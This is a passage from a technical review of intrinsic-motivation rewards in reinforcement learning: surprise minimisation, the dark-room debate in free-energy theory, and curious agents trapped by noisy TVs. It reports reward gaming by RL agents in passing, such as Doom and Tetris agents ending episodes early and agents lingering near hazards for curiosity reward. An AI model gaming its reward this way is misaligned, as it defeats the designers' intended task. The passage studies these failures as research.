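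The agent did not always find the least surprising behaviour. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it failed to reach a safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting rarely visited places. It then found a policy with less surprise overall, which suggests it had been stuck in a local optimum.

Berseth and colleagues also had to block some easy solutions during training. The Doom agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because a new one began in a similar state, so the researchers made them invulnerable. The Tetris agents quickly stacked pieces in a single tower, which ended the game while the board was still mostly empty. The researchers changed the game so that it cleared the board at that point and continued the episode, keeping its record of past states. An environment that disrupts an idle agent may therefore still fail to produce the intended behaviour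 if the agent can end the episode early.

Berseth and colleagues say that the agent's behaviour also depends strongly on which types of observation the state includes. If the state left out the fireballs and their effects, for example, the agent would have no reason to dodge. In some Doom and humanoid tasks, agents learned faster when the researchers measured surprise on a learned, compressed version of the state. In Tetris, the researchers added a picture of a box or a checkerboard to the agent's record at the start, and the agent arranged the pieces to imitate it.

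### Swarms whose members disturb one another

In a swarm, the other robots can supply the disruption. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, gave every robot two small neural networks, an actor that chooses its movements and a predictor that forecasts its sensor readings. An evolutionary algorithm scored each pair of networks by

F = (1/TNR) Σ (1 − |p − s|)

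where p is a forecast, s is the actual reading, and the sum runs over T time steps, N robots and R sensors. A perfect score is 1. The actor can raise the score only by making the readings easier to predict.

In the simplest version, 100 agents move on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so there are no walls. Each agent has 14 sensors that detect which nearby cells are occupied. It can turn 90 degrees or move one cell forward, but cannot wait. Kaiser and Hamann found nine patterns: lines, pairs, squares, triangular lattices, swirls, random dispersion and three kinds of clump. All of them allow agents to stay where they are. In a line, each agent pushes against the next, and the agents at the ends face inwards. In squares and lattices, agents turn on the spot. A neighbour can hold an agent in place, as the walls did in Lyons and Herrmann's grid.

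Crowded grids mostly produced clumps, and sparse ones produced more pairs, lines and dispersed agents. The median score of the best networks ranged from 0.71 on a 15-by-15 grid to 0.93 on a 29-by-29 grid. The higher score is only slightly above the roughly 0.88 that a predictor would get by always forecasting "empty" with 100 agents scattered at random on the larger grid. The same predictor would score only 0.56 on the smaller grid, so the agents there had more to gain from organising themselves.

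Kaiser and Hamann also tested whether one of the line patterns restores itself. They held the networks fixed and moved 12 agents out of part of the pattern, which cut the share of agents in lines from 82% to an average of 48%. After another 500 steps, the average had risen to 84%. This is stronger evidence of self-restoring behaviour than the Khepera's wall following, because they repeated the disturbance 20 times and no learning took place. However, the test covered only one evolved controller and one kind of damage.

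The designers had to fix some of the predictions to get a particular pattern reliably. They tried to produce lines by fixing the predictions for four of the 14 sensors, those pointing straight ahead and behind, at "occupied".

| Predictions fixed in advance | Runs ending in lines, 15-by-15 grid | Runs ending in lines, 20-by-20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| 4 of 14 | 36% | 90% |
| All 14 | 100% | 100% |

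With all 14 fixed, nothing remains to predict, and the score simply measures how closely the swarm matches the designer's template.

More realistic simulations produced less variety. Kaiser and Hamann placed ten simulated Thymio II robots, a small wheeled model, in arenas between 0.7 and 1.5 metres wide. A safety rule stopped a robot when it detected another robot or tried to drive straight over the boundary. Most runs ended with the robots stopped or circling on the spot. In some, the robots drove to different parts of the boundary and the safety rule held them there. Randomly generated networks produced more varied behaviour than the evolved ones but worse predictions.

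Adding small boxes that the robots could push changed little. In simulation, most robots drove in small circles, and some reversed until the safety rule stopped them. Four real robots circled in three of their four completed runs, after clearing the boxes out of the way early on, and drove backwards in the fourth. So other robots and movable objects are not enough to keep a robot active if it can find a place, or a small circle, where its readings stay constant.

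### When does doing nothing pay?

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the SMiRL reward in two small grid worlds. The agent stood still in a static maze, but in a field of randomly moving butterflies it caught them, because fewer butterflies meant fewer different arrangements to see.

An agent that never moves in the maze always sees the same state, so the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. In a ten-by-ten field, however, a butterfly that is equally likely to be in any cell adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of uncertainty even if the agent stands still, and catching the butterfly removes that uncertainty. If the agent could neither catch the butterflies nor look away, they would make every policy more surprising and give it no reason to move.

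Hugessen and colleagues used this idea to choose the reward automatically. Before each episode, their method selects whether to reward low or high surprise, favouring whichever has moved the entropy further from that of a randomly acting agent. The resulting agent learned to reach the goal in the maze, unlike the surprise-minimising agent.

Berseth and colleagues had already used random behaviour as a baseline for sorting environments. They measured how entropy under SMiRL and under RND, a novelty-seeking method, differed from entropy under a random policy, then added the two differences. A negative total indicates an unstable environment, where they expected SMiRL to do well.

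| Game | Entropy, random policy | Entropy, SMiRL | Entropy, RND | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 5.2 | 18.6 | −10.4 |
| Assault | 181.8 | 124.9 | 193.1 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 141.3 | 198.6 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 177.1 | 197.2 | 14.3 |

This measure is only a rough guide. In Assault, which has the most negative total, the agent shoots ships well but hides on the left of the screen. Also, a random policy wanders around a static maze, so an agent can have lower entropy than the random policy just by standing still. A more direct test of the condition would be to run a policy that does nothing and check whether any active policy earns more of the same reward.

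Adding a task reward does not remove the problem if the surprise term is too large. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set energy prices for simulated office workers, and added the SMiRL reward to the reward for cheap energy use. With a SMiRL weight of 0.12, the agent converged in about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000 and did equally well on cost. With weights of 0.25 or more, it settled on a worse result than an agent with no surprise term.

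Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, proposed a single reward, PRIME, for both kinds of environment. It is designed to reward the information the agent expects to gain about how the environment works, minus a penalty for randomness that learning cannot remove. In practice, it uses a bonus for rarely tried actions as a proxy for the information gain.

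They tested it in the maze and the butterfly field, with 15 training runs per method. The maze column gives the highest percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the exit, over any 20 consecutive episodes.

| Method | Butterflies caught per episode | Best share of maze episodes reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |

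The SMiRL result confirms the collapse in the maze, but SMiRL's success with butterflies is modest, since a policy that ignores where the butterflies are would catch 2.45 of them on average. PRIME did well in both environments, although RND, an older method, nearly matched it with butterflies and outperformed it in the maze.

PRIME initially succeeded in the maze, but by the end of training the agent reached the exit in only 4% of episodes. The other agents without a task reward declined too. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, because a fully explored static maze offers no more information and has no randomness to avoid, so PRIME gives the agent no reason to prefer the exit to any other cell. An agent trained on the task reward still reached the exit every time in 14 of 15 runs.

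## If minimising surprise favours a dark room, why do animals leave it?

Defenders of the theory that brains minimise surprise usually answer that animals expect food, light and movement, so a dark room would surprise them. This answer works only because the expectations serve the same function as a task reward in a learning agent. Someone still has to explain where these expectations come from or, in a robot, choose them.

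### The argument

Predictive processing theories hold that the brain's main job is to reduce the error in its predictions about what it will sense. Robots with a similar objective can end up doing nothing, as the SMiRL agent did in the static maze. Critics ask why animals don't do the same.

In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) sets out the argument that if all action serves to minimise surprise, an ideal agent should seek a place with no stimuli, because nothing surprising happens there. An animal that stayed there would starve without reproducing. Animals do not behave like this, so something other than minimising surprise must drive at least some of their actions.

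Surprise here means improbability. The surprise of an observation o under a model m is −log₂ P(o|m) bits, so an observation with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain one has none. This can differ from the feeling of surprise. For example, an elephant on stage may astonish the audience at a magic show, even though such things are fairly probable there.

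The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea from brains to all living things. Under his free energy principle, organisms survive by keeping their surprise low over time. They usually cannot calculate surprise directly, because they would have to consider every possible cause of what they sense. They can calculate free energy, which Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, define in a way that amounts to

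F = −ln P(ρ) + D(Q(x) ‖ P(x|ρ)).

The first term is the surprise of the sensory input ρ. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the organism's guess Q about the hidden causes x and the best possible guess given ρ. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Perception shrinks the second term by improving the guess. Action can shrink the first by changing the input, and switching off the input looks like the easiest way to do that.

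### Two rooms

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark debate the problem. Friston replies that the dark-room argument confuses the entropy of sensory signals, H(s), with their average surprise under the animal's own model, H(s|m). Entropy is lowest in the dark, but a dark room has low surprise only for an animal whose evolution or development has led it to expect one.

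In an invented example, an agent gets a reading of darkness, light, movement or food on each step. In the dark room it always gets darkness. In the varied room it gets light half the time, movement a quarter of the time, and food and darkness each an eighth of the time.

| What the agent expects | Average surprise in the dark room (bits per step) | Average surprise in the varied room (bits per step) |
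|---|---|---|
| Whatever its current room usually supplies | 0 | 1.75 |
| The varied room's mix, wherever it is | 3 | 1.75 |
| The same mix with light and darkness swapped | 1 | 2.5 |

The first agent learns each room's statistics and prefers the dark one. The second always expects the varied room's mix. It assigns darkness a probability of 1/8, so every step in the dark produces 3 bits of surprise, and it leaves. The third resembles a cave animal and stays in the dark. Friston points out that such animals exist.

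The three rows differ only in the agent's expectations, which we can rewrite as rewards. The reward for each reading is log₂ of its expected probability, plus 3 so that no reward is negative. For the second agent, light gives a reward of 2, movement 1, and food and darkness 0. The dark room then gives an average of 0 per step and the varied room 1.25. An ordinary reinforcement learner with those rewards would make the same choice, without any reference to surprise.

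Under these rewards, the agent values food no more than darkness, because it expects both equally rarely. If we add a third room where the light never goes off, the agent's average surprise there is only 1 bit, so an agent that expects variety would settle there rather than in the dark room or the varied one.

### Does the reply explain anything?

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, object that replies of this sort redefine what counts as surprising and may leave the theory untestable. A defender of the theory could say that the animal left because it expected light, but could equally have explained its staying by saying that it expected darkness, as in the last row of the table.

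Thornton had made much the same complaint in the 2012 debate. He imagined four camera robots at a football match, all minimising surprise, which see a pink blob in a corner of the image. They differ only in how they assign probabilities:

- One expects the colours of ordinary solid objects. It moves about to get a sharper view of the blob and crashes into a barrier.
- Another expects images made of blobs, so it does nothing.
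- Another expects texture, and wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag.
- The last understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

If a model can assign any probabilities to an animal's sensations, almost any behaviour can count as reducing surprise. Friston answered that selection limits the choice, because one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and evolution or a robot's designer would select that model. Clark was not persuaded, since many species share a woodland and each seems well adapted in its own way.

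Thornton's example also counts against Friston's answer. The robot that expects blobs has very little surprise while standing still, so a designer who selected for low surprise might well keep it. A designer who wanted a recording of the match would instead judge the robots by their footage, which is a separate measure of success, like the amount of food Barto and colleagues used to score their rewards.

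Friston accepts that part of his reply is a tautology. He compares it to the one in natural selection, where animals exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues likewise call the free energy principle a framework, not a testable hypothesis. They argue that it is useful because it generates specific models that researchers can test, for example against people's eye movements.

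This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. Saying that animals leave dark rooms because they minimise surprise explains their leaving only if someone has established what they expect from evidence other than the leaving itself. If a researcher fixes a model's expectations before observing the behaviour, the model's predictions can be wrong, so it can explain what the animal does.

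### Where could the expectations come from?

Sims asks whether the theory can specify a niche for the animal other than the dark room, and concludes that this depends on how much the theory is meant to cover.

One possible answer is that surprise minimisation explains only some of what the brain does, and a separate reward-seeking process draws the animal out of the dark room towards food. But the theory would then no longer explain perception and action by a single mechanism, which was its main attraction.

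If minimising surprise explains everything the brain does, the brain's expectations must have a source, and Sims considers whether that source is the body. The brain monitors internal states such as blood glucose and temperature. If it expects glucose to stay within a healthy range, hunger is a prediction error, and a room without food becomes more surprising the longer the animal stays.

If the theory covers all of life, evolution can supply whatever expectations a niche requires, including ones the animal never had to learn. But this brings back the worry that the theory fits everything.

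The bodily answer is the most informative of these because a physiologist can measure an animal's healthy glucose range without watching which rooms it prefers. But it does not specify much of a niche, since a dark room stocked with food would satisfy it. Sims suggests extending the account to the other senses, because mammalian eyes respond to changing light and its absence may therefore be surprising. This is possible, but the structure of an eye is weaker evidence about what an animal expects than a measured glucose range.

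Another difficulty is that the most probable outcome isn't always the most valuable one. Sims quotes examples from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. Should a wolf that suddenly finds plenty of deer eat only its usual amount? Should someone who has always been poor refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar? The two-room agent has the same problem with food.

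Sims replies that a deeper expectation, such as having enough to eat, can outweigh an expectation based on experience. In the example, the agent could expect food half the time and light only an eighth of the time. Its surprise would still be 3 bits per step in the dark room but would now be 2.5 in the varied room, so it would still leave, and it would prefer any place with more food. But the expectation is no longer a forecast, because the agent "expects" food four times as often as even the varied room supplies it.

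In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend optimistic predictions of this kind. In their account, a prediction becomes a goal when it has high precision, meaning that the brain gives its errors a large weight. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. The relative precision of predictions can change, and they give hunger strikers as an example. This describes how a commitment could override hunger, but to predict who will refuse food, a researcher would need to measure precision before the refusal.

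### Does minimising error in the long run require curiosity?

Seth and colleagues argue that an agent has to minimise its error over long periods, during which its own actions will change what it senses. It should therefore learn about the world now so that it can predict well later, even if leaving the room increases its error for a while.

This argument alone does not explain why the agent would leave the dark room. An agent that can stay there forever with zero error already has the lowest possible long-run error, so nothing it learns outside could reduce it. The argument works only if something causes error in the room, such as hunger or an intruder. Hunger causes error only if the agent expects to be fed, which brings us back to Friston's reply.

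Seth and colleagues also have a formal version, based on expected free energy, the quantity an agent minimises when it compares possible plans. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, give its terms, which we can group as

G = risk + ambiguity − expected information gain.

Risk is the divergence between what the agent predicts will happen under a plan and what it prefers to happen. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would remain even if it knew the true state of the world. Expected information gain is how much the agent expects to learn from the plan. Lower scores are better, and expected information gain lowers a plan's score, so the agent gets credit for learning even if the knowledge never reduces its errors.

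Risk equals average surprise minus the entropy of the predicted readings, so minimising it already changes the result of the two-room example. For the agent that expects the varied room's mix of readings, risk is 3 bits in the dark room, 1 bit in the constantly lit room and 1.75 − 1.75 = 0 bits in the varied room. This agent no longer gets stuck in the constantly lit room, because risk is lowest when the predicted readings match the whole mix, while average surprise is lowest when only the most likely reading occurs.

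The information term can lead the cave-dwelling agent from the table's last row to leave the dark if we add a door. The agent knows that the room behind the door is either always light or always full of movement, and considers these equally likely. Ambiguity is zero for both options. If the agent stays in the dark, the risk is 1 bit and it learns nothing, so G = 1. If it goes through the door, the risk is 1.5 bits, but it gains 1 bit of information by seeing which room it is. G is then 0.5, which is lower, so the agent goes.

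The agent would learn nothing new from a second look. Staying in the new room now has a G of 3 if the room is light or 2 if it is full of movement, so after one step of curiosity the agent follows its preferences back to the dark room and remains there.

Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, summarises the reply he co-wrote as showing that exploratory drives "suffice" to move an agent away from dark rooms. They can suffice to make it leave. To keep it out, they need a world that goes on offering something to learn, as a changing one might. A static world runs out, which is how the PRIME agent lost its reason to go to the maze's exit. (An agent with an error-seeking reward can get stuck at a source of noise instead.)

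*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also presents expected free energy as the solution. Its reason is that humans do not expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, although a bat might. This explanation depends on the preferences in the risk term rather than on curiosity.

Sun and Firestone's separate objection to the long-run reply is that people dance, ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and it is not clear that any of this improves their predictions, even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such behaviour in detail. Clark (2017), a defender of predictive processing, adds that people find some sensations, such as toothache, unpleasant even when they fully expect them.

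### An agent with a false model

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, conclude that the paradox arises mainly from the traditional belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. They define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised its weighted prediction errors, and study it with a simulated agent based on active inference, the account of action that Friston derived from the free energy principle.

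Their earlier, separate 2017 simulation of a vehicle that drives towards a lamp shows how an inaccurate model can produce useful behaviour. The vehicle has two noisy light sensors and two motors. Its internal model assumes only that each wheel turns at a speed equal to the brightness on the opposite side, and includes no lamp, map or preferred level of light. The assumption becomes true only because the vehicle acts on it, driving each wheel at that speed. The wheel further from the lamp therefore turns faster, which steers the vehicle towards the light.

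Baltieri and Buckley ran ten vehicles from random starting positions. Free energy reached its minimum within a tenth of a second, while the vehicle they tracked took about two seconds to reach the lamp. Approaching the lamp therefore did not reduce free energy any further. The vehicle went there as a side effect of keeping its wheels in line with its sensors.

Baltieri and Buckley then gave errors in the measured wheel speeds a high weight and errors in the assumed link between light and speed a low one, and the vehicles failed to move. A stationary vehicle now relied on its wheel-speed measurements, which correctly showed that the wheels were not turning, and had no error large enough to make it act. A more accurate belief about its own movement therefore produced the unwanted resting state, in line with the later paper's conclusion.

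But a false model does not always protect against dark rooms. In complete darkness, this vehicle would sense no light, expect its wheels to be still and, apart from the effects of sensor noise, stay where it was. The false belief has to suit the vehicle's surroundings, and in this case the designers supplied one that did.

### Choosing what an agent should expect

Torresan and colleagues state that specifying an agent's preferences amounts to designing a reward function. An engineer who replaces rewards with expectations still has to decide what the agent should achieve, and can make the same mistakes.

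The two-room example suggests that an agent's forecasts should change with experience, but its preferences should not simply follow those forecasts. Otherwise, an agent kept in the dark for long enough will come to prefer it. Preferences copied from recorded data have a related fault, because they give little weight to anything rare, including success. The engineer should also calculate the score for every place where the agent could stay indefinitely, which would have revealed the problem with the constantly lit room in the example.

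How the preferences change over time also matters. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. At first, the agents did not know where each move led. They compared all 256 four-move plans, of which six reach the goal. Some agents had one fixed preference for the whole episode, while others had a different preferred cell for each step, which marked out a route. The preferences were also either "hard", with nearly all the probability on one cell, or "soft", with more probability on cells closer to the target.

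All ten agents with hard preferences and a marked route reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with a single fixed preference learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering. In most later episodes at least 60% of them reached the goal.

Torresan and colleagues trace these failures to the risk term, which can favour a plan because the agent does not know where the plan leads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent gives the goal a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. A correct plan spends three steps in cells the agent knows are not the goal, at a risk of 6.6 bits each, and the last step at the goal, at 0.1 bits, for a total of about 20 bits. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over all nine cells, and the risk is only 2.7 bits per step,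 or about 11 over four steps. The risk term therefore favours the untried plan, although that plan may never reach the goal.

This attraction is temporary if the agent tries the plan and learns where it goes, so it also works as an extra incentive to explore. Softer preferences reduce the problem. A marked route with hard preferences removes it, because the correct plan then matches the preferred cell at every step. However, agents with a marked route learned less about the rest of the grid, while agents without one eventually found all six routes to the goal. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without a marked route might cope better if something blocked one of the routes, but they did not test this.

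## Why do curious agents get stuck as well?

An agent rewarded for prediction errors gets stuck when it finds something it can never learn to predict. The standard example is a television showing static. Every new picture produces a prediction error, so the agent keeps earning rewards for as long as it watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. They have redesigned the reward in several ways to avoid it, but agents can still get stuck in some situations with each version.

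### Error that learning cannot remove

Suppose an agent forecasts a coin toss with a number p, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. Its expected squared error is

(p − 0.5)² + 0.25.

The first term is reducible error, also called epistemic uncertainty, and it disappears once the agent learns to forecast 0.5. The second term is irreducible error, or aleatoric uncertainty. It stays at 0.25 however many tosses the agent sees.

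Suppose the agent can now choose on each step between tossing the coin and pressing a button that always turns on a lamp. The first press produces an error of 1, and each further press halves it. By the third press the button gives no more reward than the coin, and then it gives less. With γ = 0.9, tossing the coin forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, while pressing the button forever is worth only 1.82. Tossing the coin forever is also worth more than reaching the goal in the earlier five-by-five grid, which gave a single reward of 1.

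A designer can make the curiosity reward smaller. If we multiply it by 0.01, the coin is worth 0.025, and the goal is the better choice from every cell in the grid. But an agent that has never reached the goal has no estimate of what it is worth, and the coin may be the only reward it has found so far. The trap is then a local optimum instead of an optimum, and the agent can still spend a long time in it. (Some conversions of a curiosity reward provably leave the best policy unchanged, as a later section explains.)

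Whether prediction error is irreducible depends partly on the agent. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too little training data, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best model. Only the first makes prediction error a useful guide to unexplored places. A shuffled deck of cards has a fixed order, but an agent that can't see that order can get stuck drawing cards just as easily as flipping a coin.

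### From thought experiment to trapped agents

The problem is almost as old as artificial curiosity. According to Bhaskara's blog post *Curiosity-Critic*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction error in February 1991, and for reducing that error in November of that year. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues revived the reward for prediction error for agents that see images. They warned that an agent predicting raw pixels would stay curious about leaves in a breeze forever.

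*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a nine-room maze, starting them in the room furthest from the goal. An agent trained only on the task reward never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents eventually reached the goal reliably, which is consistent with a local optimum.

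The same study found no such trap in its video games, where curiosity often worked well. Agents with one type of curiosity reward and no task reward outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. But two later studies found natural noisy TVs in this kind of game.

One curious agent got stuck in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores a building full of hazards. In the version that Burda and colleagues used for their random network distillation study, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent near the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent rewarded for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It scored 400 points on average, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

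The other case was in Bank Heist, where a getaway car robs banks in a maze and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and re-enters. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found that a curious agent kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite that exploded at unpredictable times. It covered much less of the maze, but a designer who looked only at the score would have missed the problem, because the score went up when banks happened to reappear on top of the car.

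### A grid that is half noise

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested the problem in a 30-by-30 grid where every cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same picture, and the pictures in neighbouring cells are shifted copies of each other. In the right half, each visit produces a new random picture. The agent's model predicts the picture from the cell's row and column. The agent always moves as intended, so all the randomness is in the pictures.

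The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and keeps a running average of the reward at each cell. It moves at random 30% of the time and otherwise steps to the neighbour with the highest average, without planning further ahead. Bhaskara and Wang ran each method five times for 35,000 steps, training the model on one new picture per step, and measured the model's final error on the learnable half.

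With the error-seeking reward, the agent spent 11.2% of its early steps in the learnable half and essentially none by step 15,000. Its model finished with an error of 7.11. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 = 7.07, so the agent had learned nothing useful about the learnable pictures. Random exploration led to a much lower error of 2.35.

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Share of late training spent in the learnable half |
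|---|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Visit count, 1/√(number of visits) | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
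| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The reward in the top row uses information that agents don't normally have, so it shows roughly how well the other rewards could do.

Time in the learnable half does not fully explain the errors. The visit-count agent spent more time there than the random agent, yet its model was much worse. Bhaskara and Wang blame the time the visit-count agent spent on noisy cells, but the random agent spent even more time on them. Forgetting is another possible reason, though the experiment did not test it. The model trained only on the newest picture, so learning about one part of the grid could have spoiled its predictions elsewhere.

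### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

Pathak and colleagues' remedy is the intrinsic curiosity module. It converts each observation s into a shorter list of features, φ(s), and predicts those instead of pixels. To learn the features, a network looks at two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Features that do not help with this guess, such as the movement of distant leaves, have no reason to survive training. A second network uses the current features and the action to predict the next features, φ̂(s'), and its error is the reward:

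r = (η/2)‖φ̂(s') − φ(s')‖²,

where η sets the size of the reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested curious agents in a Doom maze where the goal was about 270 steps away and white noise covered 40% of the agent's view. The agent with learned features achieved a perfect score. An agent that predicted pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

Features learned by training a network to infer the agent's actions remove traps unrelated to those actions. They do not remove the trap of a TV with a remote control, because a sudden change of picture helps the network infer that the agent pressed the button. An agent using these features was among those that slowed down in the maze with the TV.

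*World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019) describes another way for curious agents to get stuck. Agents explored a grid of five rooms in episodes of 400 steps and saw only nearby cells. One room contained an object that jumped to a random cell on every step, and another contained an object that stayed still. An agent that sought pixel-style prediction errors watched the jumping object for 158 steps and almost never saw the still one. An agent using the intrinsic curiosity module did much better, watching the jumping object for 24 steps and the still one for 145. But when the jumping object was replaced with one that drifted randomly by one cell at a time, the agent with the curiosity module kept the drifting object in view for 358 steps and hardly ever found the still one.

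In theory, the agent's features should have left out the drifting object, because the agent could not control it. They may have included it because the agent's own movement shifts everything in its view. A drifting object's change of position, unlike a jumping object's, is therefore a clue to which way the agent moved.

### Predicting a fixed network instead of the future

Random network distillation (RND), the novelty-seeking method that appeared in the SMiRL experiments, does not predict what happens next. It passes the new observation s' through a network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network f̂ to reproduce the output:

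r = ‖f̂(s') − f(s')‖².

Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for its error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. The same observation always produces the same output, so the prediction task contains no randomness. The error is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as the agent sees similar ones. An agent moving between two familiar rooms soon earns very little of this reward, even if it can't predict which room it will be in next. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues reported an average score of 8,152 with RND, compared with 400 for an agent that used the same setup but predicted the features of the next observation from the current one.

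RND still has trouble with noise that keeps producing new pictures. A coin has only two faces, but 200 black or white pixels can form about 10⁶⁰ pictures, so nearly every one the agent sees is new. In the half-noisy grid, RND therefore failed when it received the picture and did fairly well when it received only the position. A designer may not know which part of the observation to leave out.

RND agents also showed a behaviour that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the prediction-error reward stays high because these states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, but they did not test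 this explanation. If it is right, the hazards differ from the noisy TV because a network could learn to recognise them with enough visits.

The treatment of "game over" may have contributed. For the curiosity reward, it counted as an ordinary step back to the start, so an agent that died lost only the time it took to get back to somewhere interesting. This helped exploration, because an agent that loses all future reward when it dies may avoid risky but informative moves. The task reward did not work this way, because an agent could then have collected an early reward, died on purpose and repeated the cycle forever.

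The opposite problem is that the reward runs out. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback of RND, along with its sensitivity to how the designer initialises the random network. The agent can then get worse, as Pathak and colleagues found with their own method in Super Mario Bros. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third without further training. After more curiosity-only training on the third level, the distance fell to 98. The agent could not get past a difficult point, had little left to learn in the part it could reach, and gradually lost its skills.

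### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' aleatoric mapping agents (AMAs) keep the prediction error but subtract an estimate of the noise. For each pixel, a network predicts both the next value, ŝ', and how much that value will vary, σ̂². The reward is the average over all pixels of

(s' − ŝ')² − ησ̂².

For a fair coin flip, the squared error and the variance are each 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero once the network has learned the mean and variance. This works whether or not the agent causes the noise.

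In one test, agents explored a grid of four or six rooms, where an otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. With this action available, an ordinary error-seeking agent visited far fewer states, while the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. The photographs trapped random network distillation (RND) and the intrinsic curiosity module, but the AMA continued to do well. Without the photographs, those two methods beat the AMA, which was predicting raw pixels. Adding noise subtraction to the intrinsic curiosity module also got the agent out of the Bank Heist trap, and it explored more of the maze but scored fewer points.

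The remaining weakness is the noise estimate, which the network has to learn from experience, so a new source of noise still attracts the agent at first. The estimate can also be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent most needs it. If it is too high, the agent loses its reason to explore something it could learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also set the weight η to 2 in the two video games without cutting off negative rewards. With that setting, a fully learned coin gives −0.25 per toss, so the agent would avoid randomness even when the task required it to face some.

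### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's second idea was the learning-progress reward, r = E − E'. In the one-step version that Bhaskara and Wang tested, E' is the error on the latest observation after the model has trained on it once. Rewarding learning progress should remove all reward for watching the noisy TV, since no model can get better at predicting static, but the one-step version still gives some.

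Suppose the model's forecast for heads is 0.5 and each training step moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. If the coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 0.55, and the error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The agent earns a reward of 0.05 for "progress", although it is no better at predicting the next toss. If the next toss is tails, the forecast moves back and the agent earns a reward again. Unless the training steps get smaller over time, the agent keeps earning an average of 0.05 per toss forever.

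This helps to explain why one-step progress did worse than random exploration in the half-noisy grid. Bhaskara and Wang report that it gave spurious rewards on noisy cells. The five-room experiment used a similar reward, based on comparing the model with a copy saved shortly before. With this reward, the agent was no longer drawn to the jumping object, but it watched the stationary one for only 27 steps, compared with 14 for a random agent.

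Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose, closes this leak by judging the model on observations it has not yet trained on. A second network, g, learns what the model's error was before its latest update. The reward is

r = g(o, a) − log(current squared error),

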